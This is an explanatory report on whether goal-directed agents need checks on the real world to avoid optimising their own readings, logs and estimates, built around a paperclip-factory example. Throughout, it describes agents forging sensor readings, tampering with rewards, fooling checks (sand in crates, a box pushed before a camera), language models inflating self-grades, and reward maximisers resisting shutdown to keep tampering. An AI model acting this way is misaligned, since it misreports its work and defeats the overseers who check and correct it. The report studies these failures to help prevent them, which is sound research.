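# Whether goal-directed agents need checks on the actual state of the world to avoid optimising their own outputs

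## The question, and the paperclip factory as an example

A goal-directed agent chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. Examples include warehouse robots, game-playing programs and the software agents that companies now set to work on long tasks with little supervision. Each tracks its goal indirectly, through sensor readings, records and its own estimates, which it often produces or can influence. It can therefore raise its measured success either by achieving the goal or by manipulating the measurement. Here, "optimising its own outputs" means raising a quantity that the agent generates or controls, such as a reading, report, log entry or estimate, instead of improving the world state that the quantity stands for. The question is when agents do this, and whether preventing it requires regular checks on the actual state of the world.

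This report uses a paperclip factory run by one agent as its example throughout. The agent orders wire, sets the machines and decides what to repair. A counter over the chute shows how many pieces came through in the last hour. The agent copies these figures into a log, which keeps a running total. It then uses the log and what it knows about faulty pieces to estimate how many good paperclips are in the store. The paperclips themselves are separate from the counter's figures, the log and the estimate.

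### The loop

At every moment the factory is in some world state, which is how things are outside the agent, including how many paperclips are in the store, how much wire is on the reel, and whether a machine is running or jammed. The agent has no direct access to this state. It receives only an observation, which is whatever reaches it at one time step through its sensors, tools or messages. It then takes an action, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next observation.

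Two things inside the agent connect what it observes to what it does. Its internal model represents how the world works: what each action leads to, and which readings each state of the world would produce. Its belief state is its current set of probabilities over the possible world states, given everything it has done and observed so far. The standard treatment of this set-up is by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Its usual name is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the model is correct, as *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* explains, the belief state holds everything in the agent's history that bears on its choice, and the agent can keep it current by Bayes' rule:

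new b(s) ∝ P(o | s) × Σ P(s | s′, a) b(s′)

Here s is a possible present state, s′ a possible previous one, a the action taken and o the new observation. The sum runs over all the previous states, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one. The internal model supplies both P terms, so an error in either directly causes an error in the belief.

Suppose a machine either ran for the last hour or jammed at the start of it, and the agent gives the jam a probability of 0.1. If the machine ran, the counter shows 1,000 with probability 0.98. If it jammed, the counter still shows 1,000 with probability 0.05, because a fault sometimes makes it repeat the previous hour's figure. Once the agent sees that the counter shows 1,000, the probability that the machine ran is (0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 0.994.

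If the agent sets the display to 1,000 itself, the display will read 1,000 whatever the machine did. The reading then carries no information about the machine, so the agent's belief should stay at 0.9. It will stay there only if the agent's model includes the fact that the agent set the display. If the model leaves that out, the belief rises to 0.994, as before.

An agent can reach its own display, though a diagram of the loop hides this by putting the agent on one side and the world on the other. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, and nothing in the game can touch his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it and is smaller than it, so she can't hold a complete and accurate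 model of it in her head. Much of the theory of rational agents concerns agents like Alexei, but the factory agent is in Emmy's position. Its counter, the disk that holds its log and the computer that runs its model are all physical objects in or near the factory, and its actions can reach them. Theorists use the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. The factory agent's model is also much smaller than the factory, so it leaves things out.

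### Four things that "many paperclips" could mean

The loop described so far doesn't give the agent a goal. In this literature, a goal is a rule that assigns scores to outcomes, and when the scores are numbers the rule is called a utility function. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) define a simple utility function. They divide the universe into regions, assign a number to each possible state of each region, and add the numbers up. Their agent takes whichever feasible sequence of actions ends in the state with the highest total.

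The same model makes precise the distinction between terminal goals, which an agent seeks for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it seeks only because they lead to terminal ones. In the model, an agent is indifferent to a region if the agent's utility is the same whatever state the region is in, and anything it does there is purely instrumental. The factory agent might fill a warehouse with wire because wire can be made into paperclips, even though the wire itself adds nothing to its score.

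The model has no sensor. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their agent as one that picks the best feasible strategy, without observations or beliefs. This simplification is reasonable for proving results about when agents seize resources, but it also rules out the problem with the counter. Once the model includes observations and beliefs, the instruction "make many paperclips" does not specify what the goal should score. It could be the counter reading, the logged total, the agent's estimate, or the number of paperclips.

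On an ordinary day all of these rise together, so an owner might never notice which one the agent is pursuing. They diverge when the agent has unusual options. The table compares some of those options with doing nothing, assuming that 2% of pieces are faulty, the log stands at 400,000, and the agent's model accounts for its own tricks.

| Action | Counter reading | Logged total | Estimate | Good paperclips |
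|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine for an hour | +1,000 | +1,000 | +980 | about +980 |
| Pass a card under the counter 1,000 times | +1,000 | +1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Type a false 1,000 into the log | 0 | +1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Assume that 1% of pieces are faulty, without evidence | 0 | 0 | +4,000 | 0 |
| Mend a leak that would rust 1,000 stored paperclips | 0 | 0 | +1,000 | +1,000 |

The last column gives the goal the owner intended. The other columns are proxy goals, which are measurable or learned stand-ins that can diverge from the intended goal. An agent that scores itself by its counter gains as much from an hour of using the card as from an hour of production, and it will prefer the card if the card is cheaper than wire. It also has no reason to mend the roof, which is a less dramatic failure but perhaps a more likely one.

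Demski and Garrabrant discuss this pattern as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. One variety they list matches the card example exactly. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Similarly, high readings accompany paperclips as long as paperclips cause the readings, and an agent that changes the reading directly breaks that link.

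In the row about faulty pieces, the agent gains from the flattering assumption only if it judges the plan by the estimate it will hold afterwards. If it uses its present estimate, which is still 2%, it gains nothing. Much of the later argument depends on which estimate the agent uses.

### Where the paperclip maximiser comes from

The factory's product comes from a well-known thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He published it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper on superintelligences, intellects that vastly outperform the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom wanted to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, and he chose making paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system,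 and the result turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A goal that sounds harmless can therefore have disastrous consequences without any malice. The example doesn't depend on paperclips. "It could be anything," Bostrom said in an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014).

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the reasoning in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (his term for a terminal goal), so a very intelligent agent can still have a silly goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals as they are, because those means help with almost any goal.

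There is some dispute about who thought of the example. Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credit the first mention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the Extropians mailing list. They report that in his version people try to give the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside, whereas in Bostrom's version people give it the wrong goal. In Yudkowsky's version, the factory's owner could therefore specify the last column of the table correctly and still end up with an agent that pursues one of the other columns.

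Both versions assume that the machine makes real paperclips. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the agent as one that takes the action "it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips existing". This definition stipulates a link between the agent's beliefs and the paperclips that exist outside it, which is reasonable in a thought experiment about goals. An agent that instead scored actions by the reading on its counter would have no need to fill a planet with paperclips, though it might still use the planet for something else.

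Bostrom did consider agents that fail in the other direction. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses wireheading alongside the paperclip maximiser, in a chapter on what he calls malignant failure modes, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise. In wireheading, an agent whose goal is to maximise a reward signal manipulates the signal directly. A machine that covers the earth in factories and one that interferes with its own wiring may be equally clever, and the stories rarely include what an engineer would have to do to get the first and not the second. The question here is what would make an agent track the paperclips and not its own figures for them.

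Even a goal about real paperclips needs careful wording. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the machine's goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, while his 2012 paper refers to the total number in the machine's future lightcone, the region of space and time it could ever affect. Yudkowsky multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts. An agent that melted down its stock every night and remade it every morning would score well on the number manufactured but poorly on Yudkowsky's measure. All of these goals are about the world, though, so choosing among them is a separate problem from choosing whether the goal should be about the world or the log.

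### Four candidate answers

The owner naturally thinks that the agent needs outside checks. The agent writes the log and can reach the counter, so neither is good evidence of how well it is doing. Someone, or a device the agent can't control, should weigh the crates every Friday and compare the weight with the log, with a fixed rule for what happens when they disagree. A world-state check is a comparison of this kind, between the internal model or record and fresh evidence about the world. On this view, without such a check, the log will eventually record many paperclips when the store is empty.

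The opposing claim is that an agent with the right goal needs no prompting. Suppose the agent considers passing cards under the counter. If its goal concerns paperclips, it predicts that the plan will produce no additional paperclips and drops it. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point with a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a motive to hack it, whereas an agent that uses the box as it currently is to score the predicted outcomes of its plans will give a low score to hacking it. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that an agent whose top goal is X will not turn itself into an agent that wants Y if it expects less X as a result.

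Checking would then be one more instrumental goal. Suppose an inspection takes machine time that could have produced 50 paperclips, and an unnoticed jam would prevent the next hour's production of 980. If the probability of a jam is 0.1, an inspection saves 98 paperclips on average, so it is worth doing. After the counter has shown 1,000, that probability is below 0.006 and the expected saving is between five and six paperclips, so the agent leaves the machine alone. The agent checks when it expects checking to increase production, which may be less often than the owner would like.

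A more sceptical answer is that checks cannot do what either side asks of them, because a check only yields more observations. The theory of POMDPs starts from this limitation. Plans range over information states rather than world states, as *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* notes, "since the latter ones are not directly observable". Weighing the crates produces a number on a scale, and an inspector's verdict arrives as a message. Both enter the loop where the counter reading did, and could in principle go wrong in the same ways. On this view, the model can only be compared with other readings, never directly with the world. How damaging that is depends on whether some readings are much harder to corrupt than others.

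Finally, checks may create a danger of their own. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips and which has apparently made them. It can never be quite certain of the count, and each further check slightly raises the probability that it has met its goal, so it never stops checking and keeps acquiring the means to do so. Endless checking of this kind is over-verification.

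Some of these answers are compatible. Someone who thinks that checks yield only observations may still want the crates weighed, and an agent that checks unprompted might also not know when to stop. The sharpest conflict is between the owner who insists on outside checks and the theorist who thinks the right goal makes them unnecessary. They can't make much progress until it is clear which column of the table the agent's goal scores.

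## Goals defined over what the agent senses

The counter reading, in the first column of the table, is the easiest goal to build into an agent. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, a program sends the agent a number called the reward after each step, and the agent learns to maximise its total reward. The factory's reward could be the hourly count divided by 1,000. An hour that produces 1,000 pieces then earns 1, and if jams and wire shortages bring the average down to 600 pieces an hour, honest work earns 0.6 on average. The reward reaches the agent as part of its observation, so anything that alters the observation before it arrives can alter the reward too.

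### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked how ideal agents would act if they could alter their own observations. Their agents are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected score. No computer could run such an agent, but because it never overlooks a good plan, any behaviour its designers didn't want comes from its goal rather than poor planning.

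Ring and Orseau split the world outside the agent in two. An inner environment, which here would be the factory, produces an observation oᵉ. Before this reaches the agent it passes through a function d, the delusion box, so the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

At the start, d passes everything on unchanged. The agent's action consists of an ordinary action that goes to the factory and a program that sets d. The agent could set d to show 1,000 every hour without changing anything in the factory. The agent doesn't know beforehand that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored long enough to give the box's existence a probability high enough for their argument.

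The four agents compared differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. All four utility functions take the agent's history of actions and observations as input, not the state of the factory.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | 1, once, when its observations pass a fixed test; each step of delay halves the value | Produces the shortest run of observations that passes the test |
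| Prediction-seeking | 1 each time it predicts the next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How few hypotheses still fit its history at a set time ahead, weighted by their prior probability | Does not use it consistently |

### When the agents use it

The case of the reward-seeking agent comes down to a short calculation. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward from honest work. If the agent tries the box and the box exists, it gets 1. If there is no box, the attempt may earn nothing, so trying is worth at least P. If the agent works honestly and the box exists, it gets r. For the case where there is no box, Ring and Orseau generously allow honest work the full reward of 1. Honest work is then worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which equals 1 − P(1 − r). The agent is certain to use the box once the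 lower figure for trying it exceeds the upper figure for honest work:

P > 1 − P(1 − r), so P(2 − r) > 1, so P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With r = 0.9, it is about 0.91. The threshold approaches 1 as r does, because an agent that already gets full reward has nothing to gain.

Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and it may well do so earlier. If honest work yields 0.6 whether or not the box exists, trying the box is better once P exceeds 0.6. After one successful attempt, P rises close to 1 and stays there.

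*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for POMDPs in which the agent already knows how to manipulate its reward. It assumes that one action yields an expected reward of 1 in every state, while honest actions yield at most some lower amount. An agent that acts honestly therefore loses reward immediately and can't make up the loss later, because no future yields more than manipulating at every step. This holds however much weight the agent gives to future reward. The result depends heavily on manipulation being available in every state, so it doesn't cover an agent that expects its owner to repair the counter tomorrow and then watch it.

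For the goal-seeking agent, the threshold for forging depends on how long the honest job takes. Suppose its goal is to see a certain run of counter readings, which it can bring about honestly in eight steps or, with probability P, forge in three. Since each step of delay halves the value, forging is worth at least P/2³ and honest work at most 1/2⁸. The agent is therefore sure to forge the readings if P exceeds 1/32, and may do so at lower values. Each further step that honest work requires halves this threshold, so a long job gives the agent a reason to try a shortcut even when it is unlikely to work.

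The prediction-seeking agent has the simplest use for the box. It can make the screen always show the same number, which is easier to predict than readings from a real factory because those vary in small, unexpected ways.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the delusion box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can. Forged readings can't help it distinguish between worlds that contain a delusion box, because it could produce the same readings in any of them. By forging, it therefore can't reduce the total probability of its remaining hypotheses below the combined probability of those worlds. Genuine readings can reduce the total further, towards the probability of the one true world. This argument applies to an optimal version of the agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

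The paper presents its results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though it gives proofs where possible. The inequality for the reward-seeking agent is close to a full derivation, while the case for the knowledge-seeking agent is looser. The paper nevertheless concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would probably be unsuitable for practical work such as running a factory, because it would run the machines only while it could learn something from them, and it might take one apart if it could learn more that way.

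### Wireheading

The reward-seeking agent's use of the box is a case of wireheading. Africa and Ting trace the term to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one modifies its sensors so that they always register a win.

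They write the value that a reward-seeking agent gives to an action a as

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

where the sum runs over the states s and rewards r, B(s | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to s, and B(r | s) is its probability of receiving r there. The state matters only through the reward that the agent expects to receive in it. A state in which the sensor is stuck at 1 therefore scores as well as a won game.

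The comparison with rats is misleading because a reward-seeking agent need not fall into a stupor. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent receives its reward as a separate part of the observation, so it can overwrite that part and still see everything else. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do blind themselves, because they have to overwrite the observations. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which could end the forged rewards. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that the best policy for a reward maximiser that tampers with its reward includes preventing people from switching it off or stopping the tampering.

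A wireheading factory agent would thus have good reason to check the world without being prompted. It would check the power supply, the lock on the computer room and the owner's plans. It would have no reason to count the paperclips unless a shortage was likely to make the owner intervene.

### Scoring the whole history

One response is to replace the reward with a utility function over the agent's entire history of actions and observations. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called such agents observation-utility maximisers. In the factory, the utility function could ignore a reading of 1,000 if no wire had arrived that week, or if the agent had just moved a card past the counter.

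Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, disagree about whether a utility function can connect an agent's goal to its environment. *Universal agents and utility functions* describes AIXI as maximising the height of bars on a screen, with no way to connect the bars to anything in its environment, and proposes a utility function to make that connection. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* replies that a utility function over the agent's whole history still covers only what the agent can see, not what is happening outside it. This is true of the observations, but the history also contains the agent's actions, which can reveal that a reading was forged even when the reading looks perfect.

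*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped over part of a camera lens, because they follow the agent wherever it goes. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without having to push the real diamond.

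Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's inputs. An agent does this by changing the relationship between what matters for the task and what the reward function receives, beyond the range the designer intended. For example, that range includes turning a camera but not taping pictures to the lens. The factory agent tampers with inputs when it passes a card under the counter. If it rewrote the program that turns counts into rewards, it would be tampering with the reward function itself, which they treat as a separate problem with separate remedies.

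In this grid, a reward based on the whole history can solve the problem completely. The agent gets the reward only if it steps up once, steps right once and stops, which is the intended way to deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues generalise this to any task that some fixed policy reliably does. A history-based reward can avoid input tampering in such a task if the agent is rewarded only for following that policy. They add that such a reward is of little practical use, since anyone able to write it could program the policy directly. A useful reward would have to be high for every good way of making paperclips and low for every way of faking them, including ways its designer never imagined.

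### When the agent needs its own readings

Everitt and colleagues also identify a disincentive to tamper. In the grid, the agent and its reward function receive observations through the same lens, so an agent that covers the lens with fake diamonds can no longer see the real tiles. If it needs to see them to earn later rewards, tampering makes those rewards harder to earn. When the reward function has its own observations, this disadvantage disappears and the incentive to tamper grows.

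In the factory, the agent uses the counter to notice jams, so it can't tell whether the machine is running while it passes cards under the counter. Suppose the owner installs a camera over the machine for maintenance but leaves the reward tied to the counter. The agent can then forge the counter's figures without losing anything, because it can watch for jams with the camera. An extra sensor may therefore make matters worse if it improves the agent's view without changing its reward.

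Even with a single sensor, the restraint lasts only as long as the agent needs information about real production to earn its reward. Once forged readings supply the full reward, a jam no longer matters to the agent.

### What simple learners do

This argument applies to agents that plan well and know what they are maximising. An agent that learns by trial and error might never discover that it can manipulate what it senses, or might learn to repeat whatever its trainers rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a simple agent may just associate high reward with actions that satisfy people, and that only a smarter one looks for other ways to get reward.

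Even very small learners can find ways to satisfy a sensor without doing the task when those ways are easily available. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and it earned reward for every cell that didn't look dirty to a simple sensor. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had put nothing in the bin. The sensor reward gave it no reason to use the bin. In a separate comparison of hand-written policies over 20 layouts, a policy that always hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, while one that properly disposed of it averaged 23.9.

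Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still in its grip. The retrained robot covered nothing and binned two of the four pieces, but it ended its last run holding a third, which also counts as gaming under the penalty. The improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the robot had also trained on recordings of honest cleaning. Both results come from a single layout.

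Language models can do the same without any training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models text versions of gridworlds in which the visible reward differs from the real objective. The models earned high visible rewards while doing badly on the real objective, and training them on the visible reward widened the gap.

Capping the reward an agent can get from forged readings does not always protect the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested such a cap on agents that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents also had internal "needs" and earned a bonus for relieving them, capped at 0.75 per episode. A separate action reset the needs directly. On all 200 sampled layouts, finishing the task could earn more than any amount of resetting, and the best plan Metoyer found used the reset once or twice and then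 finished the task. Yet agents with the reset action solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the task rather than found a clever way to cheat. Calculations for ideal agents can therefore mislead in both directions, since a learner may miss a trick that would increase its reward, or fail at the task because of a trick that a perfect planner would use only briefly.

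With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agent went back to solving the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 it solved the task in 3 of 20 runs. Metoyer's and Osei's penalties both work because the experimenter already knew which action was the trick and could detect it every time.

### The Friday weighing

The owner proposed to fix the problem by weighing the crates every Friday. Suppose the agent receives the weight as another reading, and any mismatch between the scale and the log cancels the week's reward. An agent that scores its readings then needs the scale and the log to agree, which it can achieve by making paperclips or by filling the crates with sand. Ring and Orseau's function d already covers the scale, since it acts on the whole observation, however many instruments contribute to it. A gridworld in *MONA* (2025) includes a check of this kind, a camera that monitors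 the agent's work, and the agent can get more reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera.

A check like this can still deter the agent. Let q be the probability that the agent can make the scale agree with a forged log. Forging then earns q on average, and honest work earns 0.6, so the agent stays honest only while q is below 0.6. In a factory with worse machines, where honest work earns 0.3, the check deters forging only while q is below 0.3. If the agent gets better at tampering, q rises, and the check can stop working without any change in the readings to warn the owner.

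The weighing will help more reliably only if the agent cannot influence the result. The result must also determine the reward or go to someone who will act on it, because showing the weight beside the counter reading has no effect if the reward still follows the counter.

Africa and Ting tested part of this with two small language models, which they trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. When a model's reward was its grade for its own work, that grade rose to about 0.95 on summarising news articles, while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside score set the reward and the model didn't grade itself, accuracy reached about 0.20. When the model graded itself but only the outside score set the reward, the gap between self-grade and accuracy on summaries fell from about 0.92 to 0.55, and on arithmetic and judging film reviews it was close to zero or negative. The outside score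 removed the reward for inflated grades, but the models still graded their summaries far too generously. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether people decide to deploy it.

The other possibility is to change what the agent does with a reading. Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function over states of the world. For each state, the agent predicts both the reward its sensor will show and the reward an honest judge would give, based on all the utility functions the agent thinks possible. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. Suppose the chess program has no information about which positions are wins, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. It then assigns a probability of one third to an honest reward of 1. If it plans to rig its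 sensor to show 1, it predicts that reading with near certainty, so the predictions disagree and the rule forbids the plan. The designer doesn't need to list such tricks in advance.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the agent's reasons for acting no longer include the reward, only the expected state of the world. They leave open how to give an agent two sets of beliefs that reliably agree when there has been no tampering. A related approach uses belief-based rewards, which score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw readings. With either approach, the agent has a reason to leave the scale alone, because a forged weight could mislead it about the paperclips it is trying to make.

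## Goals defined over the agent's model of the world

Hibbard argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that an agent can have its own reasons to keep its instruments accurate. The paper responds to Ring and Orseau's results on the delusion box, and its main idea came from Hibbard thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he couldn't hear them. He wanted the dogs to be well, regardless of what he could hear, so he had a motive to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

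A model-based utility function gives an artificial agent a motive of this kind. It measures success from the agent's inferred model of the world, not directly from its observations. In the factory, this is the third column of the table, the agent's estimate of how many good paperclips are in the store.

### From history to score

The agent computes its score in two steps. It begins by inferring a model from its history h, which is the full record of its actions and observations. Among all candidate models q, it picks the one with the highest value of

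P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that the model would produce those observations given those actions, and |q| is the model's length as a program. The second factor favours short models. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A model that produces 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the fair-coin model is even one bit shorter, the agent picks it for now, though more observations could reverse the choice.

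The agent then works out its utility from the states of the chosen model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here z is one course of events that the model allows, such as the machine running all morning, and u(h, z) is the score for it. The sum weights each score by the probability of z, given everything the agent has done and seen.

An honest counter reading raises the probability that the machine ran from 0.9 to 0.994, and the expected number of new paperclips from 882 to 974. A forged reading leaves the expected number at 882, because the agent's history includes its own act of setting the display. Hibbard therefore insists that utility must depend on actions as well as observations. Otherwise the agent couldn't account for having interfered with what it observes.

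The designer can't write the scoring rule in its final form, because the agent hasn't yet learned the model the rule refers to. The rule therefore starts as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must match to something in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the approach won't work in every environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that match.

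An agent that scores the state of the world can still wirehead, as Everitt and Hutter show. They split a state into an inner part, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner part, the agent gains nothing by rigging its sensors. But the sensors are also part of the world, and a designer could write a utility function over states that gives the top score whenever a sensor is stuck at 1. An agent with that function would rig its sensor just as a reward-seeking agent would. The factory agent's model has to include both the counter and the paperclips, but its goal must score only the paperclips.

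Their proof covers a single decision. It shows that the agent has no reason to forge a reading, but not that it has a reason to take an honest one. In the example above, the agent expects 882 new paperclips before it looks at the counter. Looking might raise that figure to 974 or lower it sharply, but the average over the possible readings is still 882. The agent gains from looking only if it can then do something better, such as clearing a jam.

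### An agent that could blind itself

Hibbard's first example gives the agent a use for what it sees. The world consists of three hidden Boolean variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. They change at every step:

- new s = old r xor old v, with probability 0.99, and otherwise the opposite
- new r = old s
- new v = old r

The expression "r xor v" is true when exactly one of r and v is true. The agent has two readings, which normally show s and v, so it never sees r directly. It also has a switch that lets it set both readings to any values it likes, so the switch is a small delusion box. At each step the agent guesses whether r is true or false, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Its actions don't affect s, r or v, so its score depends only on how well it guesses.

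The agent first has to discover that r exists. The two readings usually repeat a cycle of seven pairs, with an occasional random flip. In this cycle, (true, false) is followed by (false, false) at one point and by (true, true) at another, so the current readings can't be the whole state of the world. If the agent overwrites the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, which shows that something behind the readings kept going. Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 simple candidates for the world's rules and found that only the true rules reproduce the cycle. He argues, without a complete proof, that after enough training the agent is very likely to learn the right model.

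He does prove that the agent will leave the switch alone once training ends and it pursues its goal. Let p be the agent's probability that r is true. The agent expects to score p if it names true and 1 − p if it names false, so its best expected score is the larger of the two. This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.9 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. To score well in future, the agent therefore needs evidence that will move p close to 0 or 1. Its model predicts that using the switch would hide s and v, which would make its later estimates of r less accurate and lower its score, so it keeps the switch off.

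In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 when it can see and 0.5 when it stays blind. The rules above imply that an agent that can see would do slightly better than 0.99. Since r copies the previous value of s, which the agent has just observed, it can name r correctly every time.

The argument also applies when the agent can observe the variable that matters. In Hibbard's second example, the agent must predict a visible variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. He calculates that the agent predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it never observes the variable. The agent therefore has a reason to observe the variable, but looking once after each change would serve it as well as looking at every step.

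Both worlds are small, and Hibbard lists it as a limitation that he demonstrates his claim with examples instead of proving it for a broad class of agents.

### The cost of not looking

In the first example, an agent that stops observing can still predict r by running its model forward from the last state it knew. Its predictions are correct until a random flip occurs. The chance of no flip in 50 unobserved steps is 0.99^50, or about 0.61.

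The agent's guesses decline more slowly than this figure suggests. After a single flip, its predictions still agree with the real sequence on three steps out of seven, and a later flip can cancel the effect of an earlier one. The rules give these probabilities:

| Steps without looking | No flip has occurred | The next guess about r is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
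| 100 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The agent can recover the full state by observing on two steps in a row, so occasional observation can prevent most of the decline. If each observation used resources, the agent would have to choose how far to let its accuracy fall before observing again.

### A world without surprises

The decline in the table comes entirely from the 1% chance of a flip. If flips never happened, an agent that knew the rules and the current state could predict r forever. Hibbard makes an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe and its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing.

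Hibbard later answers that the exception doesn't apply to us, because the universe is fundamentally stochastic and no agent can ever learn to predict it perfectly. This reply is weaker than it seems, because an agent uses its model to decide whether to look. If the model contains no randomness in the things that matter to the goal, the agent will see no value in looking, however random the universe is.

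An agent could easily learn such a model. Suppose the factory's machine jams with probability 0.01 in any hour, and the agent trains for 100 hours. The chance that it sees no jam is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. In that case Hibbard's agent, which picks the single model that best explains its history, would pick "the machine never jams", because that model is short and fits the history perfectly. An agent that considered many models would be more cautious. If it began by treating every jam rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 100 hours without a jam it would put the chance of one in the next hour at 1/102. That is close to the true rate, and it would still give the agent a reason to inspect the machine.

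In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his approach requires an accurate model. He adds that inaccurate models cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. If he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. Concern for his health wouldn't save him, because if he were sure the object was a hair dryer, he would see no point in examining it first.

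### Alternating between learning and acting

An agent that may be certain of something false needs a reason to check the world that doesn't depend on its current model. Hibbard briefly suggests an approach that would provide one. His agent first trains with a utility function that rewards it for learning a model, then switches to its mature utility function, which scores the goal. It can time the switch by assessing how accurate its predictions have become. He says that in many real settings the agent should keep learning after the switch, and that it could alternate periods of model-learning with periods of pursuing its goal, "possibly regulated by the agent's observations of the accuracy of predictions".

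This is an early form of periodic checking. In each learning period, the agent gathers evidence to test and improve its model even if its goal gives it no reason to. A rise in prediction errors could bring the next learning period forward. Hibbard doesn't specify how large an error should trigger the switch or how long each period should last, and neither of his examples uses the scheme.

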